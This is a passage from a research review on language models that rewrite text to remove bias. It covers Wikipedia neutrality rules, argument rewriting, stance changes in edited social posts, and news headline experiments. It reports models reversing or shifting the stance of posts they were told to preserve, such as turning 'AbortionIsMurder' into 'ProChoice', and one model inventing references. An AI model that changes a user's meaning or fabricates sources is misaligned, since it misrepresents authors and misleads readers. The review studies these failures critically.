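A language model first breaks the policy, about 15,000 words long, into 119 rules, each with a condition and an action. A condition might be that a sentence states an evaluation without attributing it. The action might be to use a neutral term, or to attribute the evaluation to a named source if the sentence mentions one. For each new sentence, a model checks one rule at a time to see whether its condition holds. A second step rewrites the sentence using only the actions of the rules that apply, about 21 on average. The model may not add facts, sources or viewpoints. If no action is possible without adding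 them, it has to copy the sentence unchanged.

The usual alternative is to search the policy for passages that resemble the sentence. This works badly because neutrality rules rarely resemble the sentences they apply to. For a sentence that calls Hamas a "militant organization", the search returns advice on describing political movements instead of the relevant rule, which is about stating a disputed description in Wikipedia's own voice.

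The test used 107 sentences from the noticeboard where Wikipedia's editors discuss neutrality disputes, each with an editor's description of the problem. A language model judged whether each rewrite had fixed that problem.

| Guidance given to the rewriting model | Fixed, DeepSeek-V4 | Fixed, Qwen3-30B |
|---|---|---|
| None | 32.7% | 6.5% |
| Passages similar to the sentence (best setting) | 60.8% | 58.9% |
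| All the rules | 63.5% | 62.6% |
| Only the rules that apply | 68.2% | 64.5% |

Choosing the right rules worked better than using all of them, but the difference was only five of the 107 sentences for DeepSeek-V4 and two for Qwen3. DeepSeek-V4 also preserved the facts slightly less well with the selected rules, scoring 4.13 on a five-point scale, compared with 4.44 with the best search setting.

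The figures in the first row probably overstate the value of the rules. If the model without rules received the same instructions, it was told to copy the sentence because it had no rules to apply. Qwen3's results fit this explanation, since it fixed almost nothing but scored 4.94 for preserving facts and a perfect 5 for fluency.

Two students also rated the rewrites of 40 sentences without knowing which method had produced them. They judged that selecting rules fixed 92% of the problems, using all the rules fixed 85%, and the search fixed 65%. The judge model's scores for the same sentences were lower, at 70%, 55% and 47.5%, but ranked the methods in the same order. The difference between selecting rules and using all of them was not statistically significant.

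The scoring penalizes models for following the instruction to leave sentences alone. To stop models from passing the test by copying, Sun and colleagues automatically counted any rewrite more than 98% similar to the original as a failure. A model that correctly leaves a sentence alone for lack of evidence therefore gets the same mark as one that misses the bias. Some of the 32% that DeepSeek-V4 failed to fix may be sentences it was right to leave unchanged. Counting such cases separately and passing them to an editor would be more useful.

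The ban on outside information also removes much of the expected benefit of rewriting whole sentences. If a sentence about Hamas does not name anyone who uses the disputed description, the model cannot attribute the description to anyone. It can only look for a more neutral term, as a word-level method does.

### Changes of argument and tone

People often ask a model simply to improve their writing, and its edits then affect more than style. In *CLEAR*, Huber and Niklaus (2025) used 57 automatic measures to compare argumentative texts before and after models improved them. The texts were student essays and very short arguments in English and German. Much of the analysis concerns a 2024 version of Llama 3.1.

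The models shortened the longer texts, mostly by merging sentences, and used longer words. Other models rated the new versions as more coherent and, with a couple of small exceptions, more persuasive. Two reviewers who compared texts without knowing which was which preferred the new version 79% of the time.

The English texts also became slightly less positive. With Llama 3.1, 335 texts shifted noticeably towards the negative and 211 towards the positive, while 203 changed little. Most had started out mildly positive, so the rewriting usually brought them closer to neutral. A more neutral sentiment score doesn't mean a text is less one-sided, because sentiment measures whether words are pleasant or unpleasant, and an essay can lose its pleasant words yet argue for the same side more effectively than before.

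In the student essays, the number of sentences that a program classified as premises (reasons for a claim) fell by 2.5 to 8.9 per text. Some reasons may have been lost, but Huber and Niklaus think many were combined into shared sentences, which would lower the count without removing any reasons. They also found that when an author had included references, Llama 3.1 sometimes invented more. It left weak arguments unchanged, including a claim that navigation errors could send self-driving cars down flights of stairs.

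They conclude that the meaning of the texts did not change overall. They measured meaning by sentiment, coherence and how the parts of a text relate to each other. None of these measures would detect a change from "suggests" to "shows", so the conclusion is weaker than it sounds on epistemic bias.

### When improving a post changes its stance

*AI-Mediated Communication Can Steer Collective Opinion* (Tsirtsis, Rawal and colleagues, 2026) provides stronger evidence of a change in meaning. The researchers asked nine models to improve Twitter posts on six contested topics, make them more engaging or write more polished versions, and told the models to keep "the user's voice and meaning". An ensemble of five classifiers then scored each post from 0 (against) to 1 (in favour).

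The table shows how often a post ended up on the other side, for a small open model from Google and for OpenAI's gpt-5.6-luna, the only proprietary model tested.

| Topic | gemma-3-12b-it, against to in favour | gemma-3-12b-it, in favour to against | gpt-5.6-luna, against to in favour | gpt-5.6-luna, in favour to against |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Feminism | 60.8% | 0.4% | 18.8% | 0.9% |
| Abortion | 16.6% | 1.7% | 5.6% | 0.9% |
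| Hillary Clinton | 11.7% | 0.7% | 2.3% | 0.5% |
| Donald Trump | 7.7% | 7.9% | 3.6% | 2.7% |
| Atheism | 1.3% | 19.3% | 3.6% | 1.5% |

The newer model did much better, but it still turned nearly a fifth of the posts against feminism into posts that the classifiers scored as favourable. Almost all of its errors on feminism went in this direction, whereas careless editing alone should produce about as many errors in one direction as in the other.

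Some of these flips may be mistakes by the classifiers, which were right about 82% of the time on feminism and may classify polite language as support. Others are clearly real. One post mocked a report of ice cracking in summer with "SO ALARMING" and a hashtag calling climate change a hoax. Ministral, a small French model, took the sarcasm literally and produced a version that cited "new research", called the ice loss alarming and ended with a hashtag for climate action. Llama 3.1 turned a post containing the hashtag "AbortionIsMurder" into a message about respect and dignity with the hashtag "ProChoice".

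The main analysis excluded posts whose stance was reversed, because a user would probably notice a reversal and reject it. Posts that stayed on the same side also shifted. Gemma-3-12b-it moved them towards approval on every topic except atheism, where it moved them towards disapproval. An author could easily accept such a change, because the new post still says roughly what they meant.

The opinions a model gave when asked correlated only moderately with such shifts (0.41). On atheism, the models' stated opinions tended to be favourable, but their rewrites made other people's posts less favourable.

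These shifts matter more when many people use the same model. Tsirtsis and colleagues describe the effect with a model of how opinions spread. In its simplest form, the AI turns an opinion x into

f(x) = mx + (1 − m)ν

Here ν is the opinion the AI treats as neutral, and m is the share of the original opinion that survives the edit. Each person then forms a new opinion from their own starting view, with weight λ, and from the edited opinions of the people around them. If everyone starts at 0.5, and ν is 0.8, m is 0.9 and λ is 0.3, one edit moves an opinion to 0.53. As people keep reading each other's edited posts, the average settles at about 0.557, roughly double the shift from a single edit. If people hold less firmly to their starting views, with λ at 0.1, the average settles at about 0.64.

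Real people don't update their opinions by a formula, so these numbers are only an illustration. But the concern about a shared direction also applies to encyclopedias and newsrooms. One model that edits thousands of articles can lean the same way in all of them, while human editors with different views may partly correct each other.

The posts were opinions, and nobody had asked the models to make them neutral, so a model told to neutralize text may not show the same shifts. But if a model changes a post's stance even when asked to preserve it, its edits need checking when the instructions invite such changes.

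### Do readers of the news respond?

Neutralized news could be worthwhile if readers trusted it more, especially readers who distrust the outlet. *Can AI Debias the News?* (Feroz and Kunst, 2026) tested this by showing American conservatives opinion headlines from MSNBC, a liberal broadcaster. The design is especially useful because one experiment replaced words and the next let the model reframe the sentence.

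In the first experiment, OpenAI's o3-mini replaced emotive words in ten headlines and the short descriptions beneath them. "Trump's new attack on the Civil Rights Act is a license to discriminate" became "Trump's new criticism of the Civil Rights Act is a permission to discriminate". Each of 176 Republicans read all ten items, some with the original wording and some with the new wording.

The changes had no detectable effect. Trust rose by 0.05 on a seven-point scale (95% confidence interval −0.07 to 0.17), so even the largest plausible increase is small. Readers were no more willing to consider the writer's view and no more likely to think the headline gave the whole story. They also did not find the new versions significantly less biased.

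Another 100 conservatives, who saw both versions of each headline side by side, did notice a difference. They rated the bias at 63.1 out of 100 before the changes and 59.4 after. The raters who assessed MODULAR and GPT-4 also compared versions directly. News readers see only one version, so these raters' scores may overstate what an ordinary reader would notice.

In the second experiment, o3-mini could restructure the sentences. Conservatives found the rewritten headlines more trustworthy and more complete, and were more willing to engage with them. Liberals did not react against the new versions. This is good evidence that reframing affects readers in a way that swapping words does not.

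It is less clear whether the reframed headlines were more neutral. The model was told to use wording that "aligns with a conservative communication style", so it was adapting the text to its audience. In the example, the order is now "viewed as permitting discrimination", with no mention of who views it that way. In the original description, the White House was making it easier for businesses to discriminate. In the new one, the aim is to simplify hiring regulations, and the change "could permit" discrimination. The new wording is fairer if the order's effects are in doubt, but if lawyers broadly agree that the order makes discrimination easier, the headline has gained conservatives' trust by understating what is known.

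Feroz and Kunst also had six OpenAI models simulate each participant's answers from that person's age, sex, race and attitudes. In the first experiment, all six predicted that replacing words would work. Bias ratings fell by 0.44 points in the o3-mini simulation but by only 0.09 among the real participants, which was not statistically significant. In the second experiment, the models usually predicted the direction of the effects correctly but overestimated the size of some, and three of them predicted a backlash among liberals that did not happen.

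Developers should therefore be wary of using a model to estimate how readers will respond. This applies to the toolkit UnBias-Plus, whose reported reduction in bias came from a model's ratings, and to *AutoJourn* (2026), which describes a system that writes and neutralizes news. That system's small neutralizing models cut an automatic detector's bias score by 82–85%, and adding a language model for difficult sentences raised the reduction to 91.5%. The neutralizers had learned from Wikipedia's one-sentence corrections, and most of the test sentences came from the same collection. A headline that replaces "attack" with "criticism" might also do well on such a test, but the conservatives who read that headline trusted it no more than before.
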